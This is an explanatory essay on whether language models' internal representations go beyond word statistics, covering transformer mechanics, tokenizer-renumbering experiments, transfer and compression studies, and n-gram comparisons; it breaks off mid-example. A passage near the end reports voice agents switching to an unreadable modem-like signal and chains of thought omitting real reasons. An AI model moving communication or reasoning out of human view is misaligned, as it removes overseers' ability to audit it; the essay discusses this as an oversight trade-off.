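# Whether a language model's internal representations are more than word statistics

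## What a language model takes in, computes and gives out

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. It produces letters, answers and computer code by repeating this calculation, with one chosen entry added to the text each time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose constants, called weights, have been adjusted automatically by a computer to fit a body of examples. A transformer handles only numbers between its input text and its output text. Researchers disagree about whether those numbers are only a compressed record of which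 words go with which, or also represent the places, people and events that the words describe.

The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a language model does, so this section takes one sentence through one model. The sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie", comes from *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), which sets out the transformer in pseudocode. The model is Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its weights and dimensions are public, and researchers have often used it to study how language models work internally.

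### From text to vectors

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model takes in and gives out. Phuong and Hutter count 36 tokens in their example sentence when every character, including the full stop, is a token, which is a long sequence for so little text. Using whole words gives about seven tokens, but then the vocabulary has to be very large, and the model cannot take in a word that is missing from it. Practical systems compromise by giving common words their own tokens and splitting rarer ones into pieces such as "pre", "ing" or "cious".

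The Llama 2 tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. The resulting vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The tokenizer also splits every number into its digits, so "2017" becomes four tokens, and it spells out unfamiliar characters as bytes. A token is therefore often a word, but it can also be a fragment, a digit or a punctuation mark.

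Suppose the input is "My grandma makes the best apple" and each word is one token. The real tokenizer may split "grandma" in two, but that wouldn't affect what follows. The marker that opens every sequence brings the total to seven tokens. Each token is represented by an integer, its index in the vocabulary. These integers are arbitrary labels, so two tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common.

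The model then looks up each integer in the embedding table, which holds one row of 4,096 numbers for every vocabulary entry. An ordered list of numbers like this is called a vector, and a token's row is called its embedding. The lookup ignores context, so "apple" gets the same row in a recipe and in "the apple of his eye". The input is now seven vectors, or 28,672 numbers, and the model does not use the integers again. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes language models in general as operating on vectors, rather than discrete tokens, after the input layer.

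Without information about position, a transformer would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The original transformer added a second vector to each embedding to encode its position. The Llama models instead encode position at every layer, using a method called rotary embedding.

### What the layers do

The seven vectors now pass through 32 layers. At each position the model carries one running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Wendler and colleagues give the update as a formula, which for a single layer comes to

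$$\text{new}_i = \text{old}_i + F(\text{old}_1, \dots, \text{old}_i)$$

where $\text{old}_i$ is the vector at position $i$ before the layer, $\text{new}_i$ is the vector there after it, and $F$ is the calculation in that layer. The vector keeps its length of 4,096 throughout. The formula also shows that a layer can use the vectors at position $i$ and at earlier positions, never at later ones.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

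Inside each layer there are two parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only part that carries information from one position to another. It works through several units in parallel, called heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "apple", the head takes the query from that position, computes its dot product with the key at every position up to and including its own, and converts these scores into weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

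$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. One head might put most of its weight on "makes", another on "best". The model sets the score for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weight zero, so the vector at "grandma" can take in information from "My" but not from "apple". *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that Llama 2 mostly keeps. At this size, Llama 2 has 32 heads in each layer, which leaves 128 numbers for each head.

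The second part is a feed-forward network, which handles each position on its own. In the form that Vaswani and colleagues gave it, the network computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector, the second shrinks it back to its original length, and a step in between replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one. The Llama models use a smoother function instead and expand the 4,096 numbers to about 11,000.

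The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden activation. With seven positions and 32 layers, this short input produces 224 of them, or about 918,000 numbers. Anyone who runs the model can save and inspect these numbers, but can't read their meaning directly. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole 4,096-dimensional space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The design therefore gives no single coordinate a meaning of its own, and researchers need indirect methods to find out what a hidden activation contains. One such method is to train a simple model, called a probe, to predict some property from the activation.

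### Back to a token

After the last layer only one vector matters for the next word: the one at the final position, where "apple" stood. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. The result is one score per entry, known as a logit. The softmax function, which already turned scores into weights inside each attention head, now turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

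$$P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "pie", 3 for "tart" and 2 for "juice", the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's calculation ends with these probabilities. A separate, much simpler program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it picks "pie", the text grows to eight tokens and the model runs again. The vectors at the first seven positions don't change, because no position receives information from later ones.

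Words, or pieces of words, therefore appear only in the lookup at the start and in the comparison with the vocabulary at the end. In between, the model adds, multiplies and applies a few other numerical functions. To predict "pie" after "apple", it has to turn the row for "apple" into a vector that scores high against the row for "pie", and along the way that vector need not match the vector of any token. The embedding table marks only 32,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the running vector can be anywhere in that space. The embedding table and the unembedding matrix together hold about 262 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, roughly four per cent, and almost all the rest are in the layers.

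Elhage and colleagues show what the layers contribute by considering a model without any, in which each embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. This model can use only the current token, so at best it reproduces bigram statistics, that is, how often each token follows each other token. After "apple" it would give "pie" the same probability in a recipe as in a report on orchards. With a single layer of attention and no feed-forward network, the model can also combine the current token with one earlier token at a time, and they show algebraically that its behaviour reduces to a table of such combinations. They offer no comparable table for a model with many layers and feed-forward networks, and in 2021 they wrote that they were very far from completely reverse-engineering one.

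### Training

Before training, the weights are random and the probabilities are useless. Training adjusts the weights with the help of a number that measures how badly the model predicts real text, the next-token loss. For a text of $\ell$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_\ell$ and a model with weights $\theta$,

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{\ell-1} \log P_\theta\left(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t\right)$$

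At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. These values are added up over all positions. If the model gave "pie" a probability of 0.84, this position adds 0.17 to the total. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would add about 10.4 at each position. The total for the example sentence therefore depends on the prediction of "grandma" after "My" as well as that of "pie" after "apple".

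The computer then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens in batches of about four million, which implies about half a million adjustments. To produce the chat versions, they trained the model further on example dialogues and human preferences, which changed the same weights again.

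The loss depends only on the final probabilities and has no term for what the hidden activations in any layer should look like. Training changes those activations only because the final probabilities depend on them, and whatever ends up in them is there because it helped with the prediction, or at least did not hurt it much.

### Architecture, interface and learned computation

It is easy to confuse what a language model takes in, what it computes and what it gives out, and the rest of the discussion is clearer if we keep them separate.

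Developers choose a model's *architecture*, the fixed plan of operations on vectors, before training sets the weights. For Llama-2-7B, it consists of the 32 layers, the 4,096 numbers per position, the 32 heads in each layer, and the formulas for attention and the feed-forward network.

The *interface* is the form in which data enter and leave the model, together with the parts that convert them to and from vectors. The model takes in tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 and outputs probabilities over the same vocabulary. The interface also includes the tokenizer, the embedding table and the unembedding matrix.

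The *learned computation* is what the trained weights make the architecture do. It includes details that nobody specified in the design, such as whether some head in layer 12 fetches the subject of the sentence, or whether the running vector at "apple" contains anything about desserts.

Training changes the learned computation but not the architecture. In the interface, the vocabulary and the form of the output stay fixed, but training sets the numbers in the embedding table and the unembedding matrix, as it sets the weights in the layers.

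A model's interface, architecture and abilities can each vary while another stays the same. Recurrent networks, which transformers have largely replaced, could take in and give out the same tokens as transformers, but their architecture passed a single state along the text from word to word. Developers can also widen the interface without changing the layers. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which vectors computed from an image enter the same sequence as the text embeddings. At the start of its training, Llama-2-7B had the same architecture and interface as it has now, but none of its abilities.

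### The dispute

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe two camps. One holds that a network trained to predict its data superficially mimics that data, so a language model holds only facts about words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives a version of this view, in which the structure inside a model may reflect which words tend to appear together rather than the things they refer to. Places in one region share vocabulary about language and weather, so their names could get similar vectors even if the model contains nothing like a map. The other camp replies that predicting words well can require representing what the words are about. Keeping track of who is in the room helps a model continue a story correctly, and a network trained to lower its loss may learn to do this even though the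 loss measures only how well it predicts words.

Both positions are plausible, and much depends on terms that the two sides do not always use in the same way. Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Experiments can test the claim that a model's representations are only "word statistics" if the phrase means counts of neighbouring words. If it means any regularity that a model could pick up from text, the claim is true of a text-only model by definition, because text is all it has to learn from. "Representation" also varies in meaning. For some researchers it is enough that they can recover a property from the hidden activations, while others also want evidence that the output depends on it. "Language-like" might refer to the input and output tokens, to the training material, or to how the vectors inside the model are organised,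 and a model could be language-like in one of these respects but not the others.

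## What the input and output format does and does not determine

Some people use two short arguments to try to settle the dispute from a language model's design alone, without examining a trained model. The arguments reach opposite conclusions, and both fail because a fact about a model's interface or architecture is not a fact about the computation it has learned.

### The argument from text

One argument concludes that a language model deals only in words:

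1. Everything that enters or leaves a language model is text.
2. A computation can be about only the kind of thing that enters and leaves it.
3. Therefore a language model's computation is about words and nothing else.

Premise 1 is true for a text-only model such as Llama-2-7B. Premise 2 is false, as an ordinary chess program shows. The player types "e4" and the program prints "e5". To choose its reply, the program keeps a table of the 64 squares, moves a pawn in that table and compares possible replies. Its computation is about a chess position, although its input and output are only moves, written as text.

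A different program might store a million recorded games and copy whatever move most often followed the moves so far. It would use the same notation and, in a common opening, give the same replies. This program does fit the conclusion of the argument. A player can't tell from the notation which of the two programs they are facing. They have to look inside the program or try a position that no recorded game contains.

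In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) puts this as a slogan: "the tokens are the interface, not the representation". The chess example can't fully support the slogan, because accepting it also means assuming that a language model represents something besides tokens. That assumption needs evidence, and Dubois draws some of it from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

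A system that has only received text cannot contain information that text does not carry. This weaker form of premise 2 is true, but it supports only a weaker conclusion, because text can carry information about the things it describes. Written chess games carry a great deal of information about chess positions, and recipes carry a fair amount about pies.

### The argument from generality

The opposite argument starts from the fact that a transformer contains no grammar and no dictionary:

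1. A transformer will process any sequence of tokens, whatever the tokens stand for.
2. If an architecture is indifferent to language, so is anything it learns.
3. Therefore the computation in a trained language model is not language-like.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote that large language models "have little to do with language" and that their name is a historical accident (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2024). He described them as a general-purpose technology for modelling streams of tokens, which could just as well be image patches, pieces of audio, choices of action or molecules as text. He would have preferred a name like "Autoregressive Transformers", where "autoregressive" means that each output becomes part of the next input.

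Karpathy was right about the architecture, but premise 2 does not follow, because his remark is about what the technology could model rather than what a given model has learned. A general-purpose computer can run any program, but while it runs payroll software, it is doing payroll. Similarly, how much a trained language model has to do with language depends on its weights, which are learned from text.

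### Renumbering the vocabulary

A thought experiment separates what the architecture contributes from what the text contributes. Suppose "apple" is number 500 in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary and "pie" is number 900. Someone then reassigns all 32,000 numbers at random, so that "apple" becomes 31,000 and "pie" becomes 12, updates the tokenizer's list, and moves the rows of the embedding table and the unembedding matrix to match.

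A user would notice nothing. The tokenizer now turns "apple" into 31,000, and row 31,000 of the embedding table holds the same 4,096 numbers that row 500 held before. The layers therefore receive the same vectors and perform the same calculation. At the end, the score that used to appear in place 900 appears in place 12, and the tokenizer's list converts 12 back into "pie". If $\pi(i)$ is the new number of token $i$, and $E$ and $U$ are the embedding table and the unembedding matrix, then

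$$E'_{\pi(i)} = E_i,\quad U'_{\pi(i)} = U_i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P'\big(\pi(t) \mid \pi(x_1), \dots, \pi(x_n)\big) = P\big(t \mid x_1, \dots, x_n\big)$$

The model's 32 layers don't use the tokens' numbers or spellings, and the spellings exist only in the tokenizer's list. If someone replaced the string "apple" in that list with a squiggle, no weight in the layers would change, and the model would calculate as before. In this sense the architecture has no access to words as words, because the layers receive only a sequence of vectors.

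The same holds for training. Suppose Meta had renumbered the tokens in its corpus beforehand and started from the same random weights, with the rows moved to match. Every prediction would have had the same loss, so every adjustment would have been the same, and the layers would have ended up with exactly the weights they have now.

The relations among the tokens would have affected the resulting layers, however, because renumbering preserves them all. The token for "pie" still follows the token for "apple" far more often than the token for "carburettor" does, and "grandma" and "grandpa" still appear in similar contexts. Training had only these relations to learn from, and they exist because people wrote the text. Shuffling the words within every sentence, by contrast, would destroy many of the relations, and the resulting layers would be different.

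*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) reports a version of this experiment. It uses a made-up language, Fake-English, created by shifting the code of every English character by a large constant. Fake-English keeps all the properties of English except the appearance of its words. BERT is a transformer that fills in missing words from the text on both sides. When trained on languages with no word pieces in common, it could still apply what it had learned in one language to another, and sharing word pieces contributed very little to this ability.

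In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) trained a small BERT on two copies of an easy-to-read New Testament that differed only in their token numbers. The first copy had a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and they made the second by adding 2,048 to every token number. Nothing in the training marked token 195 and token 2,243 as the same word. They checked how often the model's vector for a word or sentence was closest to the vector of its own copy, and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1. The trained model scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.00.

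Three links helped the model align the two copies. The copies shared special tokens, such as the one that marks a gap, they shared the vectors that encode position, and training sometimes put a word from one copy into a sentence from the other. When Dufter and Schütze removed all three links, the score fell to 0.12. When they kept the links but drew each copy from a different half of the text, so that no sentence appeared in both, the score was 0.25. Reversing the word order of one copy lowered it to 0.01, even though the same words still stood next to each other. Relations among tokens can evidently align two numberings inside a model, but the match is fragile and depends largely on word order.

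Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, took away the fixed vectors as well. Their model draws a new random vector for every token at the start of each text, so the letter "e" has one vector throughout a passage and an unrelated one in the next. Such a model has to satisfy

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p\big(\pi(x_1), \dots, \pi(x_n)\big) \quad \text{for every renumbering } \pi$$

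without any rows being moved to match. It must, for instance, give "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke".

Given a long enough text, a model can narrow down which token is which. Huang and colleagues give the example of a language with only two possible texts, "ababab" and "babbbb". After "aba", the model cannot predict the next letter, because the text may be the first one, which continues with "b", or the second with its letters swapped, which continues with "a". If the next letter is "b", only the first text fits, and the model can predict every later letter with certainty.

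Huang and colleagues tested a model with no fixed token vectors on real text, using single characters as tokens. After about 500 characters its perplexity was 3.38, against 2.00 for a standard model. This means its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between three or four equally likely characters, compared with two for the standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 the gap closed much more slowly, because most tokens never occur in so short a text. They also gave the character model English text in a substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another. By the end of a passage, a probe on the model's last layer recovered the key with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The model's layers must therefore contain a good deal of information about how English is put together, and none of it can depend on a fixed vector for any letter.

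### Transformers on other data

Karpathy is right that transformers can model many kinds of data besides text. Vision Transformers cut a picture into small squares, turn each square into a vector and process the vectors as a sequence. Other transformers are trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. OpenVLA-OFT turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

OpenVLA-OFT also shows that a model can take text as input and largely ignore it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested it in simulated scenes after swapping the instruction for that of another task. In scenes where only the instruction had identified the task during training, it followed the new instruction 97 per cent of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had also identified the task, it did so in at most 1 per cent of trials and almost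 always completed the old task. A single model trained on both kinds of scene showed the same pattern. A robot model from another family, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28 per cent of trials in the second kind of scene, so the training recipe matters as well. The instruction entered through the same interface in all these cases, and training determined whether it affected the robot's actions.

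Dubois thinks people overstate the transformer's generality. In his view, its designers built it around discrete tokens, and it handles images and video only because researchers first split them into token-like pieces. He is right that a transformer needs its data as a sequence of pieces, but an image patch need not come from a fixed vocabulary. A linear map can turn the patch's pixel values, which vary continuously, directly into a vector.

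To find out what a language model has learned, researchers have to put other data through layers trained on text, because training a fresh transformer on images doesn't show this. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each new task they trained a new input layer, a new output layer and a few parameters in between, about 0.086 per cent of the network. The tasks ranged from combining strings of bits to classifying pictures and proteins. Only the frozen attention heads could carry information from one part of the input to another, so most of the computation relied on weights fitted to English text.

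Lu and colleagues reported that this model performed about as well as transformers trained entirely on the task. It also did better than a GPT-2 with frozen random weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the model with text-trained weights classified 68.2 per cent correctly, and the one with random weights 61.7 per cent. Frozen weights from a Vision Transformer reached 72.5 per cent on the photographs but came last on proteins.

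Part of the advantage over random weights may be unrelated to language. Lu and colleagues also tried random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the trained ones. These came within about a point of the text-trained weights on handwritten digits and on nested list operations such as "the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3", but they did worse than ordinary random weights on CIFAR-10.

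The comparison with full training did not hold up. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for nearly all tasks. That rate happened to be just below the point at which the performance of fully trained models collapsed. They repeated four of the tasks with the best learning rate for each case and found the following percentages of correct answers.

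| Weights in the layers | List operations | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, then trained on the task | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained, then trained on the task | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen text-trained layers do worse than training from scratch on all four tasks, so they are not "universal computation engines" in any strong sense. They still do better than frozen random layers on every task, and much better when the model receives the photographs one pixel at a time. Starting from text-trained weights also helps on that task when all the weights are then trained. Training on text evidently leaves something in the layers that is useful for data containing no words, though the table can't show what it is.

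In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress data without changing any weights. This is possible because anything that predicts data can also compress it. Arithmetic coding uses about $-\log_2 P$ bits to encode a symbol to which the model gave probability $P$, so a symbol predicted with probability 0.84 takes a quarter of a bit and one predicted with probability 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Apart from the unit, this is the next-token loss. Better predictions make the file smaller, and bad enough predictions can make it larger than the original.

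Their main model was Chinchilla 70B, which DeepMind had trained on websites, books and computer code. To give it images as text, they cut greyscale patches out of photographs and wrote each pixel's brightness as one of 128 characters. They halved the brightness values to fit this range and stored the lost bit separately. They encoded recorded speech the same way. The resulting strings of 2,048 characters looked like gibberish, and the tokenizer split them into tokens like any other text.

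Chinchilla compressed the image patches to 43.4 per cent of their size and the speech to 16.4 per cent, according to the paper's summary, though the table of results gives 48.0 and 21.0 per cent. Either way, it did better than PNG, a standard image format, at 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a standard audio format, at 30.3 per cent. Llama-2-7B compressed the images to 53.4 per cent and the speech to 23.1 per cent. These ratios leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes and was compressing a single gigabyte of data, so it is not a practical replacement for PNG.

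The architecture cannot explain this result, because small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text alone roughly doubled the size of the image data. The researchers argue that large models do better because they pick up the regularities of a new kind of sequence from its beginning and apply them to the rest. But the small models were also trained on less varied text, so this comparison doesn't show whether size or variety matters more.

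A model can achieve a good compression ratio on photographs without representing anything they show, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in brightness and picking this up can save many bits. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete the right half of some pictures, the results were less noisy than those from gzip, a general-purpose compressor, but still incoherent. However, the experiment counts against the idea that a model trained on text can only process words. The input format does not indicate which characters stand for similar shades of grey, but the model used that similarity to compress the images.

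### How the interface constrains learning

The input and output format still determines what information reaches the layers, how that information is divided and ordered, and which distinctions the training loss can reward.

When the tokenizer makes "apple" a single token, the model receives one vector and no letters. The number of p's is then not in the input, and the model can give it correctly only if its training text revealed something about spelling. Rothermel and colleagues found a more drastic case in the code that Lu and colleagues had used for the list operations. The code dropped every closing bracket and cut off every sequence after 512 tokens, so the model could not have solved the longer problems with any set of weights.

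Usually the effect is subtler. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of a billion weights each, on one or two languages, and varied only the tokenizer. Each tokenizer had about 64,000 entries and covered 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages can include more whole words from each, so it splits fewer words into fragments. At every layer, they measured how often a sentence's vector was closer to its translation's vector than to any other sentence's.

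In the models trained on English and German, this share first reached 90 per cent at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the others. Facts also became readable in earlier layers with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, as when "Paris" became the best-scoring token for a sentence about the capital of France. One plausible explanation is that a model that receives word fragments uses its first layers to put them together.

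von Rad and colleagues found that the tokenizer changed where in the network certain representations appear, but had almost no effect on how much a model gained or lost in one language from training on another. Across the four tokenizers, the gain or loss stayed within half a percentage point of the average. It depended far more on the languages. With every tokenizer, adding English improved the models' predictions of French, left those of German about the same, and made those of Arabic and Chinese worse.

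A larger vocabulary shortens the sequence, so more text fits into the model's input, but the model then has to choose from more candidates at each prediction. Delétang and colleagues found that going from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens reduced the size of compressed Wikipedia text from 22.9 to 19.3 per cent of the original for a transformer with 200,000 weights, but increased it from 6.4 to 9.0 per cent for one with 38 million.

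A language model's output is a set of scores over its vocabulary, so a text-only model can produce a picture only by writing characters that another program draws. Likewise, a distinction can lower the training loss only if it changes the probability of some token, now or later in the text. This may explain a pattern in the models that von Rad and colleagues trained. The representations of a sentence and its translation grow closer through most of the layers and then move apart in the last one, where the model has to predict an English token for an English text and a German token for a German one.

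Left-to-right prediction also constrains the representations. In a model like Llama-2-7B, the vector at "apple" is the same in "The apple of his eye" and "The apple pie" in every layer, because it can depend only on "The apple". The model can distinguish the two meanings only at a later position. BERT uses the words on both sides, so its vectors at "apple" can differ. Left-to-right order can also suit the data badly. In the compression experiment, a pixel's left neighbour came immediately before it in the sequence, but the neighbour above it came a whole row earlier.

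Dubois adds that a language model works through text one token at a time and keeps no separate record of the situation it is describing. It has to derive anything it represents from the text so far. So if the program that picks tokens draws "tart" where "pie" was more probable, the rest of the recipe has to continue from "tart". Developers can loosen these constraints, and Dubois notes that some models learn to predict several upcoming tokens at once, from the same kind of text and with the same kind of layers.

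### Where language could sit

If a system can take in and produce text without computing in text, its developers can choose which parts of it should use language. Xie and Alanwar distinguish four places where language can be used: the input, the output, the internal representation, and communication between AI agents. They write that current systems use language in all four, and argue that it belongs at the boundary, where a system deals with people.

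Xie and Alanwar start from what language does for humans. They treat a word as an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. "Car" takes only a few bytes to transmit because the listener already has the content and needs only the number. They argue that people need such a code because separate minds must communicate over a noisy channel, and because the part of human thinking that handles one thing at a time is slow. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages measured, while the senses take in roughly a billion. A model that talks to people also faces the noisy channel, but it has no such speed limit, so Xie and Alanwar see no reason for it to use a human code internally.

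They also cite people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do algebra and work out what others are thinking. This is good evidence that human thought can do without language, but much weaker evidence about networks that learned everything they contain from text. Xie and Alanwar concede that models do not yet have this separation between language and thought, since disabling the units in a language model that respond selectively to language disables every task posed in words.

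Their term "internal representation" also covers two different things. One is the text produced in chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model outputs those steps and then takes them back as input, so they pass through the interface repeatedly. The other is the hidden activations between one token and the next, which are already vectors and need not correspond to items in the vocabulary. Removing language from the written steps is therefore a design decision, and some researchers have built models that reason without words in this sense. Only examining the hidden activations can show whether they are organised like language.

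Xie and Alanwar say that a system loses auditability when it gives up written reasoning. A person can read a chain of thought and notice that something is going wrong, but can't read a sequence of vectors. The same problem arises when agents talk to each other without human language. In a demonstration from early 2025, two voice agents established that they were both machines and switched from English to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow. Xie and Alanwar would let agents abandon human language only if a person can still audit the exchange, and they describe the choice of internal representation as a trade-off between capacity and oversight.

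They also do not claim that written reasoning is fully auditable. People give reasons for their choices that were not the real causes, and a chain of thought can omit whatever decided the answer. Hidden activations can also be inspected to some extent. In one study they review, language models that process audio answered questions about a speaker from the words and ignored the voice, even when a probe could still recover information about the voice from inside the model.

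## What "word statistics" can mean

The phrase "word statistics" has at least four uses:

- counts of short word sequences, such as how often "pie" follows "best apple"
- counts of which words occur near each other, compressed into one vector per word
- the probability of the next token, given all the text before it
- the state of affairs on which that probability depends, such as whether the pie is already in the oven

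The dispute is over whether a language model's internal representations are more than counts of word sequences and co-occurrences, which a simple program can collect from a corpus. Nobody disputes that the model computes next-token probabilities.

### Counts of short sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. An n-gram model looks up the last few tokens of a text in a table and predicts from what followed them in its corpus. If $\#$ stands for the number of occurrences, its estimate for token $t$ after the context $c$ is

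$$P(t \mid c) = \frac{\#(c\,t)}{\#(c)}$$

If "the best apple" occurs 50 times and "pie" comes next in 30 of them, "pie" gets a probability of 0.6. A table of such counts can't cover long contexts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ sequences of seven tokens, while Llama 2's training text contains only $2 \times 10^{12}$ tokens. When a context is missing from the table, a common remedy, called backing off, is to drop its earliest token and look again.

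Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared such counts with the predictions of transformers. The main model had 160 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen used plain n-grams and rules that skip a token or let any token take its place, so that "the tired dog" counts together with "the brown dog". For every prediction on 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most probable token. The table gives the percentage of matches.

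| Tokens of context | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all rules | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Best of the plain n-grams | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Backing off, no choice of rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

The 78 per cent is less impressive because the best of the 378 rules available with seven tokens of context can be chosen only after seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. Backing off requires no such choice, and it matched the model a little over half the time. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, the best rule matched the model's top token 68 per cent of the time.

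Early in training, the model's predictions came closer to all the rules. Later they moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context, while they kept getting closer to rules with six or seven. So even a small model trained on simple stories isn't a table of short sequences, although counts describe a good part of its output. As with the two chess programs in the previous section, a match between the model's predictions and a rule's doesn't show how the model produces them.

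### Co-occurrence and static embeddings

Co-occurrence counts record how often words appear near each other, ignoring their order. For *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues collected these counts from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words and counted every pair at most 16 positions apart, giving more weight to closer pairs.

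Raw counts mostly show that common words are common. To correct for this, researchers compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of all counted pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the overall shares of the two words, their pointwise mutual information is

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

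Pointwise mutual information is zero for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 0.69 for words that do so twice as often, and negative for words that do so less often. It goes to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so Karkada and colleagues used a close approximation that stays between −2 and 2.

The result is a table with 625 million entries. An algorithm compresses it by giving each word a vector $w_i$ of, say, 1,000 numbers, chosen so that the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is as close as possible to the entry for words $i$ and $j$. These vectors are called static embeddings. The program word2vec reaches roughly the same result by reading through the corpus, moving the vectors of neighbouring words together and those of unrelated words apart.

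Compression forces words to share patterns. "Grandma" and "grandpa" get similar vectors if they appear near similar words, even if they rarely appear in the same passage. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". A static embedding contains only co-occurrence information, unlike the rows of Llama-2-7B's embedding table, so it is a useful control for probes of hidden activations.

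### The probability of the next token

If the next-token probabilities $P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ count as word statistics, then so does the output of a perfect predictor that can predict the murderer's name on the last page of a new detective novel. Nobody could get the probability of that name by counting how often it followed the preceding text, because that text has never occurred before. The predictor would have to calculate it from whatever the novel has in common with other texts.

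Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and call this intuition natural but not formal. A toy example makes part of the intuition precise.

### A lamp

Suppose a corpus consists of texts like "The lamp is off: flip, stay, flip, flip. Is the lamp on? Yes." A coin toss decides whether each instruction is "flip" or "stay", and the answer is always correct. In this example, the lamp goes on, stays on, goes off and goes on again.

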